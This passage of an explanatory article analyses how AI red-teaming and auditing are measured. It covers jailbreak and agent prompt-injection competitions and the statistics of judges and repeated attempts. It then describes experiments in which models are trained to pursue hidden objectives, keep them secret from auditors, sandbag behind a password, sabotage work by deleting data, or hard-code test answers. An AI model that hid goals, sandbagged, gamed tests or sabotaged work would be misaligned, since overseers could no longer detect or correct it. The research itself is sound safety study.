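The share of attacks that worked against Grok therefore rose from 6% to 77%, although the model, the requests and the judge were the same. The lower figure is for an attacker who combines techniques blindly, and the higher one is for an experienced attacker. The models ranked in the same order whichever set the researchers used. The researchers also estimated that an attacker with their tools would pay about $58 to find one universal jailbreak for Grok by random search, and about $278 for Gemini. They left out adaptive attacks because of the cost, so the zeros for Claude and GPT apply only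 to static attacks.

That exclusion matters a good deal, judging by *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study used automated attacks, with no human expert involved, to try to get three Anthropic models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises, such as encodings and role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. An adaptive search that developed several prompts at once succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1.

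Some of that gap comes from how Franco counted attempts. He counted each of the six static disguises tried on a request as a separate attempt, but counted a whole adaptive search as one, even though it could send many prompts. Static disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Adaptive search therefore did at least eight times as well as static disguises when measured by request, compared with fifty times as well by the published percentages.

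### Two competitions to hijack agents

The largest tests of agents have been competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI and several AI companies. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which the agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a hostile message had to trick an agent checking a user's email into marking an email about an urgent contract deadline as read.

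An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid this from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

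Although only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company that wants to give an agent access to its email needs to know whether its own use resembles one of the 13. The attempts also came from people of varying skill, who could explore, fail and then reuse whatever worked. They saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and any attempt they did not submit counted as a failure.

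The researchers warn against reading the percentages as failure rates in real use. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information that real attackers usually lack. But each attack had only one turn, so participants could not coax the agent over several exchanges.

An earlier Gray Swan challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and that more than 62,000 of these (about 3.4%) succeeded. Participants eventually got every model to show every forbidden behaviour. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 7.8% of the time when attackers addressed the agent directly and 29.8% when they planted instructions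 in other material. In repeated tests with attacks from the challenge, the success rate approached 100% within ten queries for most models.

| Exercise | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, random attacks | Attack methods that work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain | 0–6.3%, depending on the model |
| Timm and colleagues, expert's attacks | The same | 0–77% |
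| Franco, static disguises | Single attempts, six per request | 0.04–0.17% |
| Franco, adaptive search on several prompts | Requests on which a whole search succeeded | 5.0–8.8% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Attempts that participants submitted and the judges passed, out of all attempts | 0.5–8.5% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Successful attempts out of all attempts | About 3.4% overall |

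### When two rates can be compared

Comparing rows of this table to rank models would make no sense. The same problem is harder to notice when one study reports two percentages side by side. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison.

A valid comparison of two attack success rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Each measured rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, and conceptual coherence means that the two underlying quantities are comparable. For example, the two-year survival rate of patients on a new drug should not be compared with the three-year survival rate of patients on an old one, however large the trial. Measurement validity means that each test accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

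To define what an attack success rate measures, a red team has to specify what counts as success, which range of harmful requests the test covers, and what the attacker knows and can do. It also has to specify how it combines the results of repeated attempts at one request. For example, it might count an attack as successful if the first response is harmful, or if any of fifty responses is.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a leading rival on the same model. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses to each request under various settings and picked the most promising, but they sampled only one response for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The comparison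 therefore could not show which attack was better.

Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models to find out what the repetition contributed. They used 49 combinations of settings, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and sampled 49 responses to each request under each combination. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose with temperature. Repeated sampling accounted for most of the effect that had led Huang and colleagues to conclude that some settings made models more vulnerable.

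The average success rate per try can stay the same while the share of requests that succeed at least once over repeated tries changes, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The average is 20%, and after 49 tries only 20% of the requests will have succeeded. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, the average is still 20%, but practically all of them will have succeeded at least once after 49 tries. Raising the temperature moved the models partway from the first pattern towards the second by giving a small chance of success to many requests that previously had none.

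In another experiment, the researchers sent 160 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone who claims that an elaborate attack works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

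### Fifty tries at the same target

If an attack has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A company that reports 2% and a critic who reports 64% could therefore be describing the same model. The relevant figure depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If a shop using the model blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, the figure is about 6%, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

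Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can't replace repeated testing. In a Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. In the screen-based test of Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 17.8% to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, when the formula would predict almost 100%.

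This is expected if some cases are easy to break and others nearly impossible. When the chance of success varies between cases, applying the formula to the average success rate overstates how many will eventually break. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Red teams can avoid both errors by measuring success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts and publishing all three results.

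### Requests that are not really harmful

Even when two tests define success the same way, either can fail to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests used in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, all of which were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. The "adult content" requests included one for tips on using dating apps. They found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. When models helped with acceptable requests like these, the published success rate rose even though the models had done nothing wrong.

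Timm and colleagues tried to avoid this by having two specialists review each of the more technical requests in their set. The specialists disagreed about some of the chemical and explosive ones, which can have legitimate uses, so the researchers also checked how the models responded without a jailbreak. The models refused nearly all of these requests, which suggests the set mostly measures what it should. A success rate can still be too low if the model detects the test and behaves better than it would in use.

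### How the judge changes the rate

The shop's judge reported nearly three times the true rate of disclosures. To work out such errors in general, call the true failure rate r, the share of failures that the judge catches T, and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags F. On average, the reported rate will be

T × r + F × (1 − r)

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. The reported failure rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the reported successes are false alarms. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge's errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of reporting at least one success in 50 attempts against a perfectly safe model.

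Auditors who know T and F can estimate the true rate as (reported rate − F) ÷ (T − F), which gives the correct 1% in this example. But when failures are rare, a small error in F can greatly distort the estimate. If the auditors believe F is 4% when it is actually 5%, they will estimate a failure rate of about 2.2%, more than double the true rate. They would need a large sample of human-checked safe answers to tell 4% from 5% reliably.

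The measured error rates of automated judges vary widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with majority human verdicts on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the successful jailbreaks, but about 17% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models used as judges flagged few harmless responses, but one caught only 6% of the successful jailbreaks and the best caught 65%.

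Gao also found that someone with access to the classifier's weights could fool it by computing small changes to the text. These changes reversed its classification of 21 of 30 responses that it had correctly flagged with high confidence.

In the FAR.AI tests, a response counted as a success only if three automated scores agreed. Timm and colleagues compared this automated judge with human labels on 600 responses and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe responses and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. They acknowledge that the tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted. With a threshold of 75%, the undercount could be considerable. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every attack, an attack would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. The misses are probably not spread so evenly, but a judge that misses more jailbreaks than it wrongly flags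 makes the published counts conservative.

Judge errors distort comparisons most when they differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. It reports failure rates of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because it tends to miss the first model's failures and to count acceptable responses from the second as failures. They also cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, reversing the ranking.

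A panel of judges can reduce false alarms. Franco had five models from five companies review every apparent success, and counted it only if at least four agreed. In one campaign against Opus 4.8, which repeatedly rewrote a single prompt, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes flagged by the quick scoring model, lowering the measured success rate from about 49% to 7.7%. The judges also differed among themselves, with the most lenient rating 66.5% of all reviewed attempts harmful and the strictest 20%.

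Some disagreement is about what counts as success, and a more accurate judge would not settle it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated methods and counts a partially successful jailbreak as a success when it scores responses as either success or failure. Human labellers at FAR.AI counted a response as a success only if it gave specific, usable guidance towards the attacker's goal. A vague answer that leaks one useful detail could easily pass the first standard and fail the second.

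### Differences between runs

Because a model's replies vary, a single run can misclassify a prompt even if the judge scores every reply correctly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. When only the random seed changed, responses flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

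An attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against the models they had originally broken. Many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. When auditors check a repair, a single failed retest is therefore weak evidence that it worked. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing one retest even if nothing has been fixed, but only about a 3% chance of failing five in a row.

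Repeating every test equally often would waste money on cases whose results are already clear. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which repeats a test while its result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Differences between versions

A newer version of a model can be easier to attack. The two types of attack that Franco ran against all three models succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest. The biggest change was in single attempts to reframe a request persuasively, which succeeded 0.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. But Franco used a different attacking model in the later round, which may account for part of the difference.

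The way a model refuses also affects the comparison. Fable 5 often gave no reply during the adaptive search. Among the prompts that each model answered, the search succeeded at similar rates: 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Declining to reply does protect against misuse, but counting only the answered prompts leads to a different conclusion about how the models compare.

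An overall rate can also hide changes in opposite directions. Timm and colleagues found that ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. Chat results also may not predict how vulnerable a version is as an agent. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection, while Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three models in Franco's chat tests.

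### Thousands of successes, few weaknesses

A red team that reports 7,000 successful attacks may have found only a few weaknesses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools against a small model on 560 tasks. One tool succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

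The researchers then trained two copies of the model, each to resist one of the collections, and tested both with three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their weakness. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked it on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The test was small, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four setups. They suggest that the tools found a trick that worked and kept rewording it, so a larger collection did not necessarily cover more kinds of attack.

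People also repeat attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An auditor who reported these as 63 vulnerabilities would exaggerate the number of things to fix, but the template they share deserves urgent attention because it works so widely.

### Proving that a weakness exists

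One reply to these criticisms is that red teams can be useful without a valid success rate. If an email makes the shop's assistant send a stranger a customer's address, the shop has a problem, however many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, saying red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", and direct their criticism at people who compare rates.

The reply is right that an existence proof is enough for deciding whether to repair something. But it does not help a customer choose between two products or help a regulator determine whether a fix has halved the risk, because those decisions depend on how often attacks succeed. An existence proof also needs a correct verdict, so someone has to read the transcript and check the logs, since a judge's false alarm can look exactly like a discovery. A red team that looks long enough may find something in any model, so a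 bare list of successes can make a strong system look as bad as a weak one.

Red teams can make such findings more informative by recording how much work each attack took. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. In two systems released six months apart, they found attacks that were similarly effective at extracting answers about biological misuse. The attack on the earlier system took 10 minutes and relied on a publicly known weakness, while the attack on the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new method. The success rates of the finished attacks would not show this roughly forty-fold increase in time.

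Expert time is an imperfect measure because it depends on who is attacking, what they already know and how lucky they are, and a later attacker can reuse the finished method in minutes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology, because the topic and the safeguards differed. OpenAI can still learn from the result that a skilled team can get past its safeguards in less than a working day, and it can use the transcript to see where to start repairing them.

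## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

A red team that finds a weakness doesn't know how many others it missed. Researchers measure detection rates by planting faults in models and giving the models to auditors who don't know what the faults are.

### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

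The researchers based the objective on a real weakness in how companies train chat models. People can't rate millions of replies, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings, and then train the chat model to score well on those predictions. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which a chat model can learn to exploit. The researchers made exploiting these mistakes their model's general aim, so it would do whatever it had learned reward models favour, even when users didn't want it.

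In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 odd preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in unsuitable recipes and film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. Next, they trained it to favour replies that acted on these preferences. Finally, they had an automated red team interrogate the model and trained it to keep the objective secret. The model also acted on five preferences that they had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned the general aim as well as a set of habits.

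The hidden objective was harder to extract from the copy than from the original model. Two ways to question such a model are to have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and to have it continue a description of "the assistant" in the third person. With the original model, these techniques revealed something about the reward-model preferences in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. With the copy, both rates were close to zero after the secrecy training. Both models had the same objective, so an auditor's chance of finding a planted fault also depends on which model the researchers use and how they train it.

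Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an automated investigator, a language model with tools for chatting with the target, analysing its training data and examining its internal signals. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it stuck with its first idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The tools for searching training data and examining internal signals were key to its success. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, so its success rate may be lower on unfamiliar faults.

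Anthropic tested another agent on ten other planted behaviours. The agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and elicited seven of the behaviours, though a person still had to read the transcripts.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One hidden objective is not enough to compare auditing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play "PRISM-4", an assistant from a fictional company.

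Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution.

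The researchers planted each behaviour in PRISM-4 in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and another on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it.

Many of these models would admit to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. To prevent this, the researchers used an automated red team to collect confessions, rewrote them to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the results. The milder version of this secrecy training used only the rewritten replies, while the stricter version also penalised the original confessions. According to the researchers' online summary of *AuditBench*, before this training the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stricter version reduced these rates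 to about 2% and 1%. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two versions of secrecy training gives 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025. The researchers told it that PRISM-4 had a planted behaviour and let it work until it had written 25,000 tokens, or word fragments. It then narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses. A judge, also a language model, counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set.

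| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the target's internal signals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

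The three best tools each used a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and collect the target's responses. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, it succeeded in 34.5–35.0% of runs, no better than with ordinary chat.

Petri is an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. An auditor model turns a short instruction into a long conversation with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. For AuditBench, Petri was used to run about 318 conversations with each target, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 that scored as most concerning or bizarre. Most of Petri's standard instructions give the target chances to commit serious sabotage, but most of the 14 planted behaviours are of other kinds.

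### The effect of the planting method

The best tool's overall success rate of 58.0% combines very different results for models trained on documents and models trained on conversations. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder secrecy training and 82.6% after the stricter kind, so its success rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. Both groups had the same behaviours. The tool gives the target a piece of text to continue, which resembles the training on documents, so this planting method probably made the models trained on documents unusually easy to expose.

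Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (models with document training and milder secrecy training) and 22.2% on the hardest (models with conversation training and stricter secrecy training). On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the investigator do worse. If the researchers had built only the easiest group, they could have recommended several tools that don't help the investigator on the hardest group or make it do worse.

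Tools that examine the target's internal signals did better than chat on the easiest group but never matched the best prompt-based tools. This is surprising because the secrecy training taught the models only to resist questioning.

### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined each tool's output without the investigator and found that some tools produced strong clues that the investigator failed to use. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

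The investigator often barely used the tool. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. For behaviours that the batch version reliably revealed in models trained on documents, the investigator found the right answer in only about 15% of runs with the simpler tool. The batch version helped largely because it tried many different prompts without the investigator having to think of them.

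A tool can also lead the investigator away from a method that works. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to follow up on ideas from Petri, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. The honesty tool caused similar trouble by making targets admit to faults they didn't have.

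The investigator can see a relevant clue and still fail to work out what it means. For the model that cheats on impossible programming problems, one tool found internal signals related to the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested whether the model would tailor its answers to the tests. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

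The researchers expect more capable investigators to narrow the gap. For now, showing that a tool produces informative output is weak evidence that it will help auditors find more faults.

### What ten guesses can hide

An investigator allowed ten guesses succeeds if any one of them is right, and the instructions encouraged it to submit close to ten. If it made ten guesses in each of 100 runs and succeeded in 58 runs, perhaps 58 of its 1,000 guesses would be right. An auditor would then have to check about 17 guesses for each real fault, unless several guesses in a run described the same one. Counting only the investigator's first choice would be more useful to an auditor with little time.

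The judge was fairly strict in compensation. A guess had to name the specific behaviour, so "the model is biased" would fail. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which reuses the AuditBench investigator to look for planted preferences, similarly requires it to name the preference, such as owls or Fanta. But in both experiments the investigator has information that auditors of a real system lack. In *Distill to Detect* the researchers tell it to look for a preference of some kind, and in AuditBench it starts with the information that there is a fault to find.

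Some of the guesses marked wrong may describe real faults that the researchers hadn't planted, since reporting such a fault would have scored nothing. The researchers didn't remove Llama 3.3's existing oddities, and their own training introduced a new fault. In the first version of the models, some targets finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message as well. A check found this in 20.3% of the transcripts, and the researchers traced it to faulty examples in the stricter secrecy training. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments.

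The 896 runs per tool are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they involve only 14 behaviours. With Petri's summaries, the investigator recognised the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but it recognised the model that cares excessively about animal welfare in 37, compared with 60. Petri's overall score was less than five points lower, and a different choice of behaviours could easily have reversed the order, an uncertainty that more runs on the same 56 models would not resolve.

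*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) is a study of AI code review with planted defects. Its original statistical test treated 24 results as independent, and the main finding did not hold after a correction for related cases.

### Audits that include sound models

All 56 AuditBench targets have a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model. An investigator that always reports a fault would do well on this benchmark but be of little use to a company deciding whether to release a model. Two smaller experiments that included models without the fault in question had opposite results.

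The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team could give any model odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

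The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their transcripts looked like genuine failure. The sound models had harmless habits that made them look suspicious.

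In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance, and the auditors caught the one they had missed earlier. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, since the training brings out the ability in either case.

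*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at the company, for instance by deleting data, and included two sound models for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. One of the researchers, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

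Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. The other two had explicitly stated their intention to cause harm, and Petri's scores for individual transcripts nearly always identified their sabotage. But this evidence disappeared when Petri combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

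The saboteurs did nothing to evade an audit, whereas the red team in the sandbagging game built its models to defeat the auditors. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Neither experiment gives a precise detection rate. If the three saboteurs were a random sample of such models, catching all three would still be reasonably consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With only two sound models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

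### From planted faults to natural ones

Since the 1970s, software engineers have planted bugs in programs to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding. Suppose the online shop's engineers plant 20 faults in its refund software. The auditors find 18 of them, along with 9 natural faults that nobody knew about. They have found 90% of the planted faults, so if they have also found 90% of the natural ones, the total number of natural faults is

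9 ÷ (18 ÷ 20) = 10

One natural fault should therefore remain. But if the auditors are only half as likely to find a natural fault as a planted one, they have found 45% of the natural faults, so the total is 20 and 11 remain. Chance also adds uncertainty, because finding 18 of 20 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%. At 68%, there would be about 13 natural faults in total, even if both kinds were equally easy to find.

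*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) expresses doubt that anyone can ensure this equality in neural networks for vision, given the size of the models and the complexity of their visual inputs. AuditBench illustrates the problem for language models. Suppose auditors use its best tool on a new model and find six natural faults. The model has about seven in all if natural faults are as easy to find as those planted with documents, but about 19 if they are as hard to find as those planted with conversations. The auditors cannot tell which estimate to use, or whether either is close.

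Natural faults could be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal signals, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, without any reasoning about it that auditors could read. A model that came to underperform by accident, or that planned it in writing, might be easier to catch.

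Researchers can also plant faults that are too easy to find. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), a simulated car had accidents in around a third of runs before anyone planted a fault. The researchers could detect only obvious faults against this background, so they planted those. Random testing found them all, so the more sophisticated method under study could hardly do better. An accident with another cause could also be mistaken for detection of a planted fault.

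A planted fault may be too weak to test an audit fairly. If auditors miss a behaviour that a model hardly ever shows, the cause may be weak planting more than a poor audit. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the smaller models released with AuditBench by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour, and tested their method on seven of them.

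### Testing a method on faults that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues then tested their own method on both planted and natural faults. It relies on the idea that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has it. Auditors write examples of the behaviour they suspect and briefly train the model on them, allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. They then do a second training run with a comparison model or an unrelated behaviour. If they allow too few weights to change, neither run succeeds, and if they allow too many, both do. Between these extremes, usually at 3–25% of the trainable weights, the first run progresses faster if the model already has the suspected behaviour.

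The researchers first built five pairs of models, each with one model that had a hidden behaviour and one that didn't. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models in each pair, but the training method distinguished them in all five. It also distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original model, using examples that were related to the planted behaviour but didn't match it exactly.

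Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. Nobody planted this fault, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered it. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the trainable weights change, the model reached 64% of the score it reached with unrestricted training on this behaviour. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%. They also distinguished Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

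These results are good evidence that the method works on some natural faults. But it can't replace an open-ended search, because auditors have to suspect a behaviour before they can write examples of it. Kane and colleagues didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so its detection rate in practice is unknown.

### Stronger investigators and better blinding

The AuditBench results apply to Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, with a fixed budget and particular instructions. A stronger investigator might use the same tools more intelligently, so auditors may be able to exceed the 35.5% success rate with ordinary chat. The investigator's instructions and materials also matter. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor model different resources, such as a codebase or transcripts from a related benchmark, and warns that audit results can depend on this context.

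A stronger investigator may also find ways to cheat. For example, if the software that adds a planted fault leaves traces in an error message, the investigator can discover the fault without auditing the model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes precautions against this in an experiment with GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model than Haiku 4.5. The investigator's only tool was a calculator that let it query medical prediction models. The researchers added the faults in the calculator's code, kept that part of the code out of error messages, and checked that each faulty model answered in the same form as its sound counterpart. They also gave the investigator sound models to audit, and for two of these they ran additional audits in which it could see the weights.

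## Experiments on how much access, data and computing power auditors need

The company decides what auditors may see in a real audit, whereas the researchers decide in an experiment with planted faults. Outside auditors have mostly been limited to sending prompts and reading replies. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They compared the techniques that each kind of access makes possible, and other researchers have since begun to measure how much the extra access improves the results.

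### What auditors gain from deeper access

Auditors who see only a system's replies cannot examine its parts separately. If the online shop's assistant doesn't give out an address, the model may have refused, or a filter may have removed the address from its reply. The shop needs to know which happened before it changes the filter. Asking the assistant isn't a reliable way to find out, because language models' explanations of their answers often don't match how the models produced those answers.

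White-box access makes attacks more efficient. Auditors can calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and then make the changes that move the output most towards a failure. This works especially well on images, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Words can't be adjusted so finely, but programs can still use gradients to choose which words to swap, often producing gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Auditors without this access can get some of the same benefit by computing an attack on an open model and trying it on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

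Internal signals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, a model might tailor its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, auditors can only compare its replies to conservatives and liberals. If they could also see its internal signals, and no classifier could tell from those signals which kind of user the model was talking to, they would have better reason to believe that it treats both alike. But a weak classifier might miss information that the model uses. Finding the information wouldn't prove the fault either, because a model can register a user's politics without tailoring its answers to them.

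Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. A small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. If a model's weights might leak or customers can fine-tune it, auditors therefore need to know what it could do after such training. In AISI's sandbagging game, further training also restored the models' hidden abilities.

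Development records help auditors choose and carry out their tests. Developers may spend weeks or months finding fine-tuning settings that work, and auditors who receive the code and settings don't have to repeat the search. If auditors learn that an unrepresentative group rated the model's answers, they know to test for particular biases. Auditors can also find problems directly in the training data. Outside researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

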